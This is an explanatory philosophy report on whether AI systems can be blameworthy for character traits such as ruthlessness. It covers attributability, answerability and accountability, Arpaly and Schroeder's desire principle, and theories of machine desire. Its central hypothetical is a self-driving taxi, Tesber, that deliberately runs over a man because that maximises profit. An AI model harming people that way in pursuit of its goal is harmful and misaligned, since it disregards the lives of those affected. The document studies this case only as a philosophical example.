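# Judging AI systems as ruthless, selfish or unjust: character, blame and fitting disapproval of machines

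## Being responsible for what an act shows about you

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and its conduct that makes moral praise or blame appropriate. Philosophers usually hold that normal adults can be morally responsible for what they do, and that very young children and non-human animals cannot. AI systems are a harder case. They drive cars and help care for patients, and people call them ruthless, selfish or unjust, words they otherwise use only for one another. Some of this talk is surely loose. Whether any of it could be literally true depends on what kind of responsibility the words presuppose. Many accounts distinguish several kinds, one of which requires much less of an agent than the others.

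Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, introduce that less demanding sort of responsibility with two people who step on your foot. Abegail does it because somebody pushed her, and Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. Everything else is equal, including the pain. You would probably think Babila cruel and disapprove of what she did, but drop any such thought about Abegail once you learned of the push. These reactions seem correct, and the harm can't explain why they differ, since it is the same in both cases. They differ because only Babila's act shows something morally relevant about the person who did it.

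Babila is responsible in the sense philosophers call attributability, which means that her act shows something about her that makes a moral evaluation of her correct. You can think Babila is cruel and still think that she does not deserve punishment, perhaps because you doubt that anyone ever does. You can also think she is cruel without thinking that she owes you an explanation.

### Three senses of responsibility

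The idea that attributability is a sense of responsibility in its own right goes back to Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), a reply to the philosopher Susan Wolf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Wolf had criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their "real self", roughly the values and desires they endorse. If a traumatic childhood produced that self, Wolf argued, tracing a bad act back to it is a superficial kind of assessment, and real blame requires a deeper one.

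Watson agreed that there is more to responsibility than attribution but denied that attribution is superficial. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* describes Watson's first face of responsibility as covering acts expressive of "who she is and where she stands on questions of value". People care a great deal about that when they decide what to think of one another. The second face is accountability, which means that others can properly hold an agent to demands and respond with resentment or sanctions if the agent fails to meet them. Sanctions are a burden, so they raise questions of fairness. A man whose squalid upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop respect for a standard may have grounds to object when others hold him to it, but he has no comparable objection to merely being judged cruel, if he is.

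In a third sense of responsibility, answerability, others can properly ask an agent for its reasons for what it did. David Shoemaker introduced this sense in a 2011 article and developed it in the book *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015). He starts from P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson observed that our reactions to an injury depend heavily on whether it came from malice, indifference or an accident, and concluded that we react to the quality of the other person's will: the good will, ill will or lack of good will that the conduct expresses. But Strawson left it unclear what a "will" is, and interpreters have taken it to be character, judgment or regard for others. Shoemaker (2018), in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, accepts all three readings and links each to its own set of feelings and its own condition that an agent must meet to be responsible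 in that sense.

| Sense | What others assess | Typical feelings | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration, disdain, contempt | Cares and commitments of its own |
| Answerability | Judgment | Regret, pride, disapproval, disappointment | Access to reasons against what it did |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Anger, gratitude | Empathy |

Suppose a man with psychopathy talks a friend out of her savings. On Shoemaker's account, his impaired empathy leaves him unable to take other people seriously in the way that regard requires. Anger at him is therefore unfitting, because it demands that he acknowledge the slight, and he cannot perceive it as one. He still has cares and commitments, so contempt for him can be entirely fitting. He can also weigh some reasons, so it makes sense to ask him why he did it. He is responsible in the attributability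 and answerability senses but not in the accountability sense. Whether real psychopaths fit this description depends on contested psychology, but the description seems coherent, which is enough to show that the senses are distinct. It is also a natural first model for a machine that has goals but no fellow feeling. But Shoemaker takes cares to be emotional dispositions, so a machine without emotions might fail even his test for attributability. Anyone who wants to include such machines has to explain caring in some other way.

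Altehenger and colleagues call the reaction to Babila attributability blame. It combines a negative moral evaluation of the agent with disapproval of the conduct, and it involves no anger, resentment or indignation. In an example they adapt from Miranda Fricker, two people hear that there will be a strike in France. One thinks the lorry drivers are at fault for being greedy, and the other thinks the management is at fault for being stingy. Both are blaming someone in an ordinary sense of the word, and neither need be angry.

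Critics of similar accounts complain that blame of this kind is too close to mere negative appraisal, like marking an essay down. They may be right that "blame" is the wrong word, but it matters more whether the evaluation is true and the disapproval correct. A more awkward problem is that Shoemaker's table lists disapproval under answerability, with disappointment and irritation, and disdain under attributability. If he is right, the two halves of attributability blame have different requirements, and a machine with no access to reasons against its conduct could merit disdain for its character but still be the wrong sort of thing to disapprove of.

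### Smith, Talbert and the case for a single sense

Angela Smith rejects this division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Her paper *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) responds to a 2011 article in which Shoemaker drew the same distinctions. On her account, a person is responsible for an action, attitude or oversight if and only if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgments, meaning her judgments about what is a reason for what. These judgments need not be conscious. A woman with sincerely egalitarian beliefs may still treat a stranger's race as a reason for distrust, and it makes sense to ask her to justify that, though not to ask her to justify her height. Smith thinks that all moral criticism, including calling someone cruel or cowardly, carries this demand for justification, at least implicitly.

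One of Shoemaker's counterexamples is the mother of a serial killer who still cares for her son although she judges him worthless. He argued that her care reflects on who she is but is not based on any judgment she could defend. Smith replies that a mother who had given the boy up at birth would presumably feel no such care, which suggests that the care responds to a shared history, and a shared history supplies reasons. She admits that she sees no way to settle who is right about such examples.

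Smith puts more weight on another argument. Shoemaker's article counted a psychological feature as attributable to a person if it helps explain their motives in moral life. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) does that, but hardly anybody holds people responsible for having it. Smith imagines someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting Bill in hospital, then takes the word back after learning that Joe has severe OCD. She thinks the speaker does so because Joe is not answerable for the attitudes that kept him away.

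The observation about Joe is right, but it does little to decide the issue, because a defender of separate senses can explain it just as well. On that view, Joe's absence turned out to show nothing about how much he cares for Bill, much as Abegail's step showed nothing about how she regards you. Smith's argument counts against the loose wording she attacks, but it has less force against a theory that requires the act to express good will, ill will or a lack of good will.

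Smith argues against the split between answerability and accountability using Shoemaker's story of a husband, George, who buys his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and a variant in which he has several affairs. The wife is disappointed in the first story and furious in the second. Shoemaker saw two kinds of responsibility here, but Smith sees one kind, and a much worse failing in the second story. This is the more persuasive half of her case, since the wife could get furious about the flowers without anything about George having changed.

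Matthew Talbert defends a closely related position. In *Attributionist Theories of Moral Responsibility*, Talbert (2022) describes it as the view that an agent is open to praise or blame solely because of morally significant features of her orientation towards others that are attributable to her. She need not have had voluntary control over the conduct, or even have been able to respond to the moral considerations against it. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, had already questioned the extra competences Shoemaker uses to distinguish his three forms of responsibility. Smith calls the one real kind of responsibility answerability and Talbert speaks of attribution, but both hold that once an act is attributable to an agent in the right way, she is responsible for it in every sense that matters.

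On Smith's view, a machine whose conduct met the condition would be open to the whole range of moral responses, including resentment and demands that it justify itself. It could not be truly selfish but exempt from anger. If its conduct did not meet the condition, the machine would not be responsible in any sense. Calling it "selfish" could then be at most an unwelcome description, because Smith allows nothing between unwelcome description and criticism that calls for an answer.

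For Smith, whether a system can be responsible in this sense depends on whether it makes evaluative judgments. Altehenger and colleagues do not claim that any AI system does, but they point out that if some do, theories that base quality of will on normative judgment would also imply that AI systems can be blameworthy. Language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text and usually trained further to act as assistants, make Smith's condition look easier to meet than it is, because they will produce a justification for almost anything on request. The condition is that the conduct itself reflected an evaluation of reasons, and a fluent defence afterwards is weak evidence of that, in people as well as in machines. Altehenger and colleagues also assume that attributability is one kind of responsibility among several. They need this assumption to call a machine blameworthy without also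 making it a proper target of resentment.

### Excuses, exemptions and minimal agents

Abegail has an excuse because, although she is a responsible agent, this movement of her foot did not express her will. A toddler who stamps on your foot has an exemption instead. Strawson thought that some agents, including children and people "wholly lacking" in moral sense, are exempt from the demands we make on one another. We take what he called the objective attitude towards them, and regard them as things "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Engineers ordinarily regard AI systems this way, and they too speak of training them. The dispute about machines is mostly about whether they are exempt, which depends on whether they have a will, good or bad, for their conduct to express.

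Only an agent can have a will. On the least demanding conception, a minimal agent is a system that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on the basis of both. This definition doesn't mention a body or feelings, and a company can plausibly satisfy it because it has accounts, sets targets and makes decisions. Altehenger and colleagues cite Christian List, who used the analogy between group agents and artificial ones to argue that some AI systems can be responsible for what they do.

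Minimal agency differs from phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Both differ from sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences such as pleasure and pain. A creature that experienced colours but nothing good or bad would be conscious without being sentient. Much of the disagreement about machine character is about which of these an agent needs before its conduct can show cruelty or selfishness. Babila is obviously conscious, so we cannot tell from her case whether her consciousness is part of what makes her cruel.

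### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine does serious harm and no one seems morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) credits Andreas Matthias with arguing in 2004 that such gaps are growing. On most analyses, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some causal influence over it, could have known what their actions might lead to, and acted freely. A system that learns may do things that its designers did not program and its users could not predict, so neither group seems to have the control or knowledge that responsibility requires. If the machine itself cannot be responsible either, then no one seems to be. In the older problem of "many hands", by contrast, so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to pick out the one to blame. For example, in the 1980s the Therac-25,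 a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing and overconfidence all played a part, and many of those involved could have acted differently.

If machines can be responsible in the attributability sense, the assumption that they cannot be responsible is false. Whether this closes the responsibility gap depends on what one thought was missing. Robert Sparrow, who writes on autonomous weapons, is mainly concerned with whether anyone can deserve punishment, and a machine does not deserve punishment just because it is ruthless. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is any gap. He understands responsibility as answerability and adds that the answerable party sometimes has a duty to explain. His model is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing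 wrong, but he caused a kind of harm that every driver has an obligation to guard against, so the family may ask him to answer for it and he must. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, Kiener looks for people in a similar position, who might include the engineers who wrote the control software and the team that tested it. On his view, there are many people to ask, and the vehicle's character doesn't matter to who must answer.

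On the remaining reading, the gap is the absence of anything morally responsible in some important sense. Altehenger and colleagues claim only that attributability could help if the gap is understood this way. That result is fairly modest, because the parents of a child killed by a driverless lorry probably want someone who can answer to them, and a true description of the lorry as ruthless does not give them that. Nor does it clear anyone else, since a machine's designers and users can be blameworthy even if the machine is too.

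## The argument that an indifferent machine can be blameworthy

A machine can be blameworthy in the attributability sense only if it has a good or bad will that its conduct can express. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some machines have one now or will soon. They consider systems that already exist or very probably will soon, rather than the humanlike robots of science fiction. These systems move about, process information about their surroundings and learn to do things nobody directly programmed. The argument starts with an example of two taxi drivers.

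### Travis and Tesber

Travis is a taxi driver whose main goal on the road is profit. He has learned that he earns most by driving fast, and that obeying traffic rules usually pays but breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. There is no room to drive around him, and stopping or turning back would delay Travis significantly. It is dark, the passengers are deep in conversation, and Travis realises that nobody will find out, so he runs the man over.

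Travis has nothing against the man and would have been just as happy if the lane had been empty. But he had an obligation to stop and help, and he ignored it because he gives no weight to moral considerations. Altehenger and colleagues think his conduct shows that he is ruthless and selfish, and few readers will disagree.

Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same main goal. It has learned the same things about speed and traffic rules, and it regularly monitors its passengers and surroundings. In the same lane, it detects a man lying in the road, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit, and does so. The argument only requires that somebody could build Tesber, even if no regulator would license it.

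If indifference is enough to make Travis blameworthy, and Tesber is just as indifferent, then Tesber is blameworthy too. Denying that indifference makes Travis blameworthy is an unattractive reply. It is more natural for an opponent to look for a difference between the drivers. Perhaps Travis is literally indifferent, while Tesber is indifferent only figuratively, as a snowstorm is to the people caught in it. Altehenger and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Tigard for this sort of reply.

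The likeness between the two stories can't answer it, since the story about Tesber uses words such as "goal" and "infers" from the start. They need an account of indifference that does not presuppose a mind like Travis's, and they find one in Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014), a book on the role of desire in moral psychology. With its help, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is blameworthy for its behaviour if the lack of an intrinsic desire for the right or good explains that behaviour.
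2. AI systems like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber lacks an intrinsic desire for the right or good.
4. That lack explains why Tesber ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running the man over.

Premise 2 depends on what desires are, which is itself much disputed. The premise distinguishes Tesber from a brick, which also lacks a desire for the right, but has no desires at all and so never does anything because of what it wants. The premise also supports premise 4, because Tesber's lack of a good desire explains little unless Tesber is the sort of thing that could have had one.

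### Arpaly and Schroeder's principle

On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, to care about something is to have an intrinsic desire for it, which means wanting it for its own sake. Someone who wants money only to buy a boat does not care about money in this sense. Good will consists of intrinsic desires for what is right or good, and ill will of intrinsic desires for what is wrong or bad. An agent is blameworthy for behaviour if ill will or a lack of good will rationalizes it.

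To rationalize behaviour is to make sense of it in light of what the agent wants. Arpaly and Schroeder assume, roughly, that an act makes sense when it is the agent's best bet for satisfying its intrinsic desires. A desire can cause behaviour without rationalizing it. A poker player's desire to win might make her hands shake, but shaking doesn't help her win. The absence of a desire can help rationalize an act because it leaves the agent's other desires unopposed. Tesber wants profit and has no desire that counts against killing, so its desires favour driving on.

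Other philosophers understand caring differently. Shoemaker ties it to emotional dispositions, and Chandra Sripada ties it partly to an agent's normative judgments. Altehenger and colleagues use the desire-based account to avoid claiming that machines have emotions or make normative judgments. They acknowledge that the principle is controversial and that they presuppose it, so their conclusion is only as secure as the principle.

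#### Complete and partial right

An intrinsic desire can be for the complete right or only for part of it. The complete right depends on which moral theory is correct, and Arpaly and Schroeder do not take sides. If act utilitarianism is true, the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, and a desire for the complete right is a desire to maximise happiness. A desire for the partial right is a desire to do something one has a moral reason to do, even if other reasons can outweigh that reason. Likely examples are desires to relieve suffering, to tell the truth, to distribute goods equally and to avoid killing.

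Tesber wants to maximise profit, which is not the complete right on any moral theory worth considering. It also lacks the partial desire that matters in the lane, the desire to avoid killing. In the story profit is Tesber's main goal, while in the argument it is Tesber's only intrinsic desire on the road. The difference matters little, because Altehenger and colleagues say that by lacking a desire they mean lacking a sufficiently strong one, and a faint desire to avoid killing that always lost out to profit would not be strong enough. Arpaly and Schroeder's wording makes blame a matter of degree, so a taxi with that faint desire would presumably be somewhat less blameworthy.

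The desire must also be for the right thing under the right concept. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *In Praise of Desire* explains this with Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim from slave-catchers although he believes Jim is someone's property. Arpaly and Schroeder praise Huck because they think he intrinsically desires that everybody be treated with respect. If he were moved only by a desire never to turn in a friend, he would not deserve the praise, since a friend might be planning something dreadful. The reviewer thinks Huck would then plausibly be showing moral indifference by putting friendship above everything else.

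A machine could therefore behave impeccably and still have no good will. A self-driving taxi that brakes for pedestrians because collisions are expensive is like Travis on a night with witnesses. A taxi trained to have an intrinsic aversion to hitting anything its cameras classify as a pedestrian is a harder case. That aversion is closer to a desire to avoid killing, but it would also make the taxi swerve for a shop dummy.

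On this account, praise requires a good desire, but indifference is enough for blame, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. This greatly helps the case against Tesber, since nobody has to find any malice in it. Altehenger and colleagues also think that machines could show good will or ill will. They credit partial good will to an imagined healthcare robot whose intrinsic desire to relieve suffering explains what it does. A combat drone would show ill will if its only intrinsic desire in combat were to kill people, including people who have done nothing to make themselves legitimate targets.

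#### From persons to machines

Arpaly and Schroeder wrote their principle for people, so applying it to a taxi extends it. Their formulation, which Altehenger and colleagues quote before simplifying it, covers when "a person" is blameworthy for "a wrong action". A description of their book on the website of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences calls intrinsic desires "states of the brain". Other philosophers have declined to make a similar extension. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) treat fairness as a matter of how much concern a decision-maker has for people from different groups. They look for that concern in the decision-maker's utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the decision-maker favours them. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King hold that Arpaly and Schroeder's account does not apply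 to the decision-making algorithms they study. Altehenger and colleagues reply only that their own subject is full-fledged AI systems.

Without the word "wrong", the principle would make Tesber blameworthy for innocent behaviour. Suppose Tesber takes a banker to the airport. If it had had a strong intrinsic desire to relieve suffering, it might have spent the hour delivering food to a shelter instead, so the lack of a good desire seems to explain the trip. Restoring the word solves this problem, but then Tesber is blameworthy only if it did something wrong. Altehenger and colleagues say that Travis had an obligation to stop. They don't say that Tesber had one, and it is not obvious that a taxi can have obligations. The simplest repair is probably to restrict the principle to harmful behaviour that would be wrong if a person did it in the same circumstances. Tesber would then still be blameworthy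 for not stopping, whether or not machines have duties.

The principle also seems to judge some people too harshly. Addicts sometimes act on a desire for a drug that far exceeds their desire to do right, which by this principle should make them some of the worst people. Yet we think less badly of a parent who leaves infants in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine than of one who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that the addict's desire is weaker than the behaviour suggests, because habit drives much of it and because cravings are out of proportion to the desires behind them. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is unconvinced, because cruelty does not become more excusable when it becomes habitual and strong cravings look like good evidence of a strong desire.

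If the reviewer is right, blame depends on the struggle to resist desires as well as on the desires themselves. That would do little to excuse Tesber. Addiction seems to excuse people partly because they are fighting something they find hard to control, and nothing in Tesber resists its desires.

### How an absence can explain an act

Tesber's desire for profit helps explain what it did. But profit is not bad in itself, so this desire alone does not make Tesber blameworthy. The explanation also has to include a desire that Tesber lacks, and it is puzzling how an absent desire can explain anything.

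Arpaly and Schroeder show that an absence does not explain an outcome merely because the outcome would have been different if the absent thing had been present. If Tesber had wanted strongly enough to avoid killing people, it would not have run the man over, but that alone does not show that the missing desire explains why it did. They give the example of someone who says that the crops failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to all creatures on Earth. The crops would have survived if the aliens had done so, but nobody would accept this as the reason they failed. "The crops failed because the rains did not arrive", by contrast, is a good explanation.

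Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish the two by how easily the absent thing could have been present. Philosophers put this in terms of possible worlds, complete ways things might have been, and call a world nearby if it differs little from the actual one. The rains come and the crops survive in some nearby worlds, but aliens hand out eternal life in none of them. An absence explains an outcome only if the absent thing makes a difference in nearby worlds where it is present.

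Philosophers who work on causation have independent reasons to want some such restriction. In *Omissions as Possibilities*, Bernstein discusses a plane that crashes after a technician fails to perform a safety check. The plane would also have been fine if Barack Obama had performed the check, yet we do not count his failure to do so as a cause. Bernstein explains this by saying that the technician's check came close to happening and Obama's did not. James Woodward similarly holds that one person's failure to give another a drug causes a death only if giving it was a "serious possibility".

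Nearness is imprecise, however. Bernstein (2016), in *Omission Impossible*, understands it as similarity between possible worlds and says that the line between an omission and a mere absence is vague. The line can also shift with context. It would normally be strange to say that Obama failed to water your plant, but not if he had secretly promised to.

Altehenger and colleagues therefore have to show that there are nearby worlds in which Tesber has an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, and that in those worlds it spares the man. They say that its designers could have implanted the desire, or that Tesber could have acquired it by learning in the right environment. With that desire, it would presumably have stopped or turned around. They treat the condition as necessary and leave the rest of the theory of explanation to others, so Tesber could meet it and the explanation could still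 fail for another reason, though it is hard to think of one here. If you asked why a taxi had driven over a man, "it was built to care about nothing but profit" would be a good answer.

### Dogs, toddlers and rattlesnakes

If indifference is enough for blame, the principle may apply too widely. Dogs and toddlers presumably have intrinsic desires, but neither have one for the complete right, and a rattlesnake surely has no desire for any part of it. It seems to follow that all of them are blameworthy when they hurt someone, and most people think they are not.

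Altehenger and colleagues first reply that the absence of a desire does not explain what these creatures do. Biology limits what a dog or a toddler can want, so there are no nearby worlds in which it has a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people. Altehenger and colleagues see no such limit in principle on what an AI system can want. On their view, Tesber's indifference can therefore explain what it does, as the missing rain can explain an outcome, while the rattlesnake's indifference is no more an explanation than the missing aliens are.

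This is plausible for rattlesnakes but less so for toddlers, who will usually have the relevant desires in a few years without anything remarkable happening. A simple desire would also be enough to prevent many of a toddler's bad acts. When a two-year-old bites his sister, a desire not to hurt her would have stopped him. There are surely nearby worlds in which he has that desire, and he may even have had it earlier that day.

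Their second reply is that the implication would not be so bad, since blame of this kind does not call for punishment. Parents do call toddlers selfish, and not always as a joke. This reply is better than the first, but Smith and Talbert could not use it, because on their view a blameworthy toddler would also be a proper target of resentment. Altehenger and colleagues admit that combining the principle with that view has implausible implications.

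Another way to exempt animals is to require a capacity for moral agency directly. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, and defines free will as the capacity for intentional agency, choice between alternatives and control over the resulting actions. Animals might have free will on this definition and still largely lack what moral responsibility requires. This approach would not depend on nearby worlds, but it would also make it harder for Tesber to count as blameworthy.

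### Three further cases

So the nearby-worlds condition has to make sense of explanation by absence, and it has to exclude dogs from blame while allowing that taxis can be blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues apply it to Tesber and to the animals and children in the objection. The three cases below are new to this report and raise problems for the condition.

Consider first a thermostat that turns the heating down at eleven each night. During a cold spell, an elderly lodger dies. The thermostat had no desire to keep him alive, but nobody thinks it was ruthless. The condition seems to give the right result here, because a simple thermostat cannot represent people and so could not easily have wanted anything for them. But suppose the manufacturer almost fitted a much cleverer controller that could represent people and want things for them. It is then unclear whether there is a nearby world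 in which this thermostat cares about the lodger, or only one in which a different device hangs on the same wall. It would be odd if the thermostat's blameworthiness depended on which is true.

Suppose a taxi is exactly like Tesber except that its goals are sealed in hardware, so that once it has left the factory nobody can alter them and it cannot learn new ones. It runs the man over for the same reason Tesber did. If we consider only changes made after it left the factory, there is no nearby world in which it wants to avoid killing. There is one if we also consider changes to its design, since an engineer could have chosen a different goal. Altehenger and colleagues mention designers implanting the desire, which suggests that changes to the design count. But they also say that the programmer could easily have changed Tesber "given a sufficient degree of flexibility" in its design, and the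 sealed taxi has none. It is sensible to judge the sealed taxi exactly as ruthless as Tesber, so they should count changes to the design.

In the third case, Travis has a brother, also a taxi driver, who was born with a condition that prevents him from developing any concern for other people. He reaches the lane and does what Travis did. If his condition comes from a single mutation, a world without the mutation may be near enough for him to be blameworthy. If it comes from hundreds of genes acting together, so that no small change would have made him care, the world in which he cares is remote. The requirement of nearness would then block the explanation, and he would not be blameworthy for his indifference. That can't be right, because the number of genes involved has nothing to do with how ruthless he is.

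The brother is a particular problem for Altehenger and colleagues because of what they say about psychopaths. They respond to the worry that Travis is a psychopath, and therefore not blameworthy, by citing prominent theorists, including Talbert, Watson and Shoemaker, who think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. Whether those theorists are right is a separate debate, but they do not reach their view by asking whether the psychopath could easily have cared. Talbert explicitly denies that a blameworthy agent must have been able to respond to moral considerations. If some psychopaths are indifferent for deep biological reasons, the nearby-worlds condition implies that their indifference is no more blameworthy than a rattlesnake's. A psychopath who wants to hurt people would still be blameworthy under the other half of Arpaly and Schroeder's principle, but one who only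 wants money would not.

The condition is also hard to reconcile with their reply to people who think that being programmed excuses a machine. They answer that the origin of an agent's ruthlessness does not affect whether the agent is ruthless. But how easily an indifferent agent might have been otherwise depends heavily on how it came to be indifferent.

#### Does being easy to reprogram make a machine worse?

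Suppose Tesber's owners lock its software at noon. It drives the same way before and after, and it runs over and kills one man in the morning and another in the afternoon. If nearness mattered to blame in its own right, Tesber would be more clearly blameworthy for the morning's death, since an engineer could still have fixed it then. That seems wrong. The ease of fixing Tesber is a reason to blame the engineer who didn't bother. If it affects our view of Tesber at all, it should probably make us think a little better of it, as we do of someone who would have changed their mind if a friend had spoken to them.

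Altehenger and colleagues could answer that nearness is only a threshold. In Arpaly and Schroeder's wording, the degree of blame depends on how far the act manifests a lack of good will, and an agent well past the threshold is no worse than one barely past it. This reply deals with degrees of blame, but the brother still falls below the threshold.

We could also relax what counts as a near possibility. Bernstein argues that even impossible omissions can be causally relevant, as when a mathematician loses a medal because she failed to prove that 2+2=5. Which similarities matter depends on context, and here the relevant ones concern the mathematician and her proofs, not the laws of arithmetic. Similarly, we could hold the lane, the man and the driver's other beliefs fixed, and ask what the brother would do if he cared, however remote that possibility is. Both he and the sealed taxi would then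 be blameworthy. But we can ask the same question about a rattlesnake, so Altehenger and colleagues would lose their first reply about animals and have to rely on their second.

It might be better to ask whether the agent can represent what it fails to care about. The brother knows that a man is lying in front of him and will die. The sealed taxi also detects a man and infers what will happen if it drives on. A thermostat represents only temperature, and a rattlesnake presumably has no idea of a person's death. This test gives the intuitive result in all of these cases without asking how anyone's goals could have been different. It puts toddlers somewhere in the middle, roughly where people put them. But much now depends on what "detects a man" means. If Tesber only attaches the label "pedestrian" to a patch of an image, it may be closer to the thermostat than it seems in the story.

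### If the conclusion seems absurd

Many people will find the idea of a blameworthy taxi so counterintuitive that they would sooner reject whatever implies it. Altehenger and colleagues have two replies. One is that their argument would still be interesting, because it could be read as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a set of premises by deriving something unacceptable from them. It would then show that either an influential account of responsibility is false or some standard theories of desire are.

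This is a fair point, although a sceptic has more choices than those two. She could reject the step from a missing desire to an explanation, and the three cases above give her some reason to. She could also accept Arpaly and Schroeder's original principle, which is about persons, and refuse to extend it. But then she would need to explain what about persons matters, because saying "Travis is a person and Tesber isn't" only restates the disagreement.

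They also reply that the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it does not call for harsh treatment of Tesber. They doubt that such a limited claim is highly counterintuitive.

There is a little evidence about what people find intuitive. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public desire to punish AI, reports a finding by Stuart and Kneer about a robot that causes harm. Participants agreed that the robot knew harm would occur, and they did not regard this as a figure of speech. So ordinary people do not always treat mental words as metaphors when they apply them to machines, although Tigard's reply would lead one to expect that they do. But the finding concerns knowledge, and the argument about Tesber depends on desire. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), an experimental study of blame for artificial agents, concentrates on knowledge because ascribing desires to such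 agents is "much more controversial". People who are willing to say that Tesber knew the man would die may still be unwilling to say that it wanted the money.

The same research makes the second reply less reassuring in practice. *Till I can get my satisfaction* concludes that conditions are ripe for the public to want formal punishment of AI. Altehenger and colleagues can consistently say that Tesber is blameworthy and that nobody should punish it, but people who agree that it is blameworthy may still want it punished.

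## Whether a machine can want anything

The case against Tesber requires Tesber to be able to want things. Altehenger and colleagues go through the main theories of desire and argue that machines count as having desires under most of them. They note that desires are mental states, so if Tesber has desires, it has a mind in a minimal sense, but it would not follow that it has conscious experiences, emotions or a sense of itself.

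This is a sensible approach when philosophers disagree so much about what desires are, but the theories do not all support attributing desires to the same machines. A taxi that is still learning, the same taxi after its owners switch the learning off, and a language model answering questions can get three different verdicts.

### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the standard functionalist view, a state is a desire because of its role in producing action. On a simple version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. The desire is intrinsic if this disposition does not depend on a more basic desire. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, and this tendency does not depend on any further aim, so on this view it intrinsically desires profit.

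A functionalist could object that Tesber has no beliefs, because real beliefs must help produce speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this standard would also exclude most animals, all infants and some people with severe aphasia. Their reply seems right. The standard also has an odd result for language models, whose internal states do little except produce sentences. A functionalist who insists on speech should be more willing to attribute desires to a chatbot than to a dog.

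With language models, it is harder to tell which desires are intrinsic. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and instructions so that it can make plans and act on them. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If it sent out invitations and ordered decorations, it would seem to want the party. But it would presumably have planned a funeral just as diligently if the description had said "funeral" instead. A caterer who would do either for the same fee doesn't intrinsically desire the party, and perhaps the agent doesn't either.

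The comparison is not decisive, because the caterer wants the fee rather than the party. The description might have caused the agent to want a party, as a film might cause you to want to visit Rome. One could test this by telling the agent that the person who wrote the description no longer cares about the party. If the agent drops the plan at once, it was probably only following instructions, but if it carries on, it seems more likely to want the party for its own sake.

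### Desire as a state with a function

Teleofunctionalists identify a desire with a state that has the function of causing certain behaviour. A state can have this function even if it sometimes fails to perform it, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. In animals, these functions come from evolution and learning. Altehenger and colleagues argue that design can also supply them, since otherwise even an android with all our dispositions and our way of processing information would have no desires. On this view, Tesber's profit-seeking state is a desire if its designers put it there to produce profitable driving, or if it developed through learning because it had that effect.

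In the first stage of training, developers adjust a language model to predict the next word of text that people wrote. When the model continues a story about a jealous duke, an internal state presumably keeps track of what the duke wants. The function of that state is to get the duke's lines right, not to bring about his rival's death. Later training strengthens responses that people or automatic graders approve of, and this could give other states a function much more like that of a desire, such as getting software to pass its tests. So a teleofunctionalist should care more about this later training than about how fluently the model talks.

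### Desire as part of a reward system

Arpaly and Schroeder, whose principle about blame the argument uses, hold a third view, the reward theory. On this theory, to desire something intrinsically is to have a reward system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. Altehenger and colleagues explain it with two dancers. Ella moves her left foot forward, Louis moves his right foot back, and Ella smiles at him. When Louis's brain represents her smile, a positive learning signal becomes more likely. The signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own, so he will probably respond the same way next time. On the reward theory, Louis therefore intrinsically desires that people smile at him.

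Some AI systems learn by a similar mechanism. In temporal-difference learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the learning signal is a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* is the situation the system was in, *s′* is the one it reached by acting, and *r* is the reward it received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are its estimates of the total future reward from each situation, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error δ (delta) is positive if things went better than the system predicted and negative if they went worse.

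Suppose a taxi's reward is its profit in pounds. It is waiting at a junction from which it expects to make £20, so V(s) = 20. It takes a back road, pays a £2 toll, and arrives outside a theatre from which it expects to make £30. So r = −2 and V(s′) = 30. If γ = 0.9, then

δ = −2 + (0.9 × 30) − 20 = 5.

The back road was £5 better than the taxi had estimated, so the taxi becomes more likely to take it from that junction. It also raises its estimate for the junction, V(s). If it corrects the estimate by a tenth of the error, V(s) goes from 20 to 20.5. After many such trips V(s) approaches 25 and the error approaches zero, so the taxi learns less and less from that road.

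The formula helps to show that the system's intrinsic desire corresponds to whatever it is set up to count as reward, which for the taxi is money. The error can't be the desire, because it is zero when everything goes as expected, and Louis does not stop wanting smiles once he can count on them. V is more like a desire for a means, since the taxi assigns a high value to the theatre only because fares come from there.

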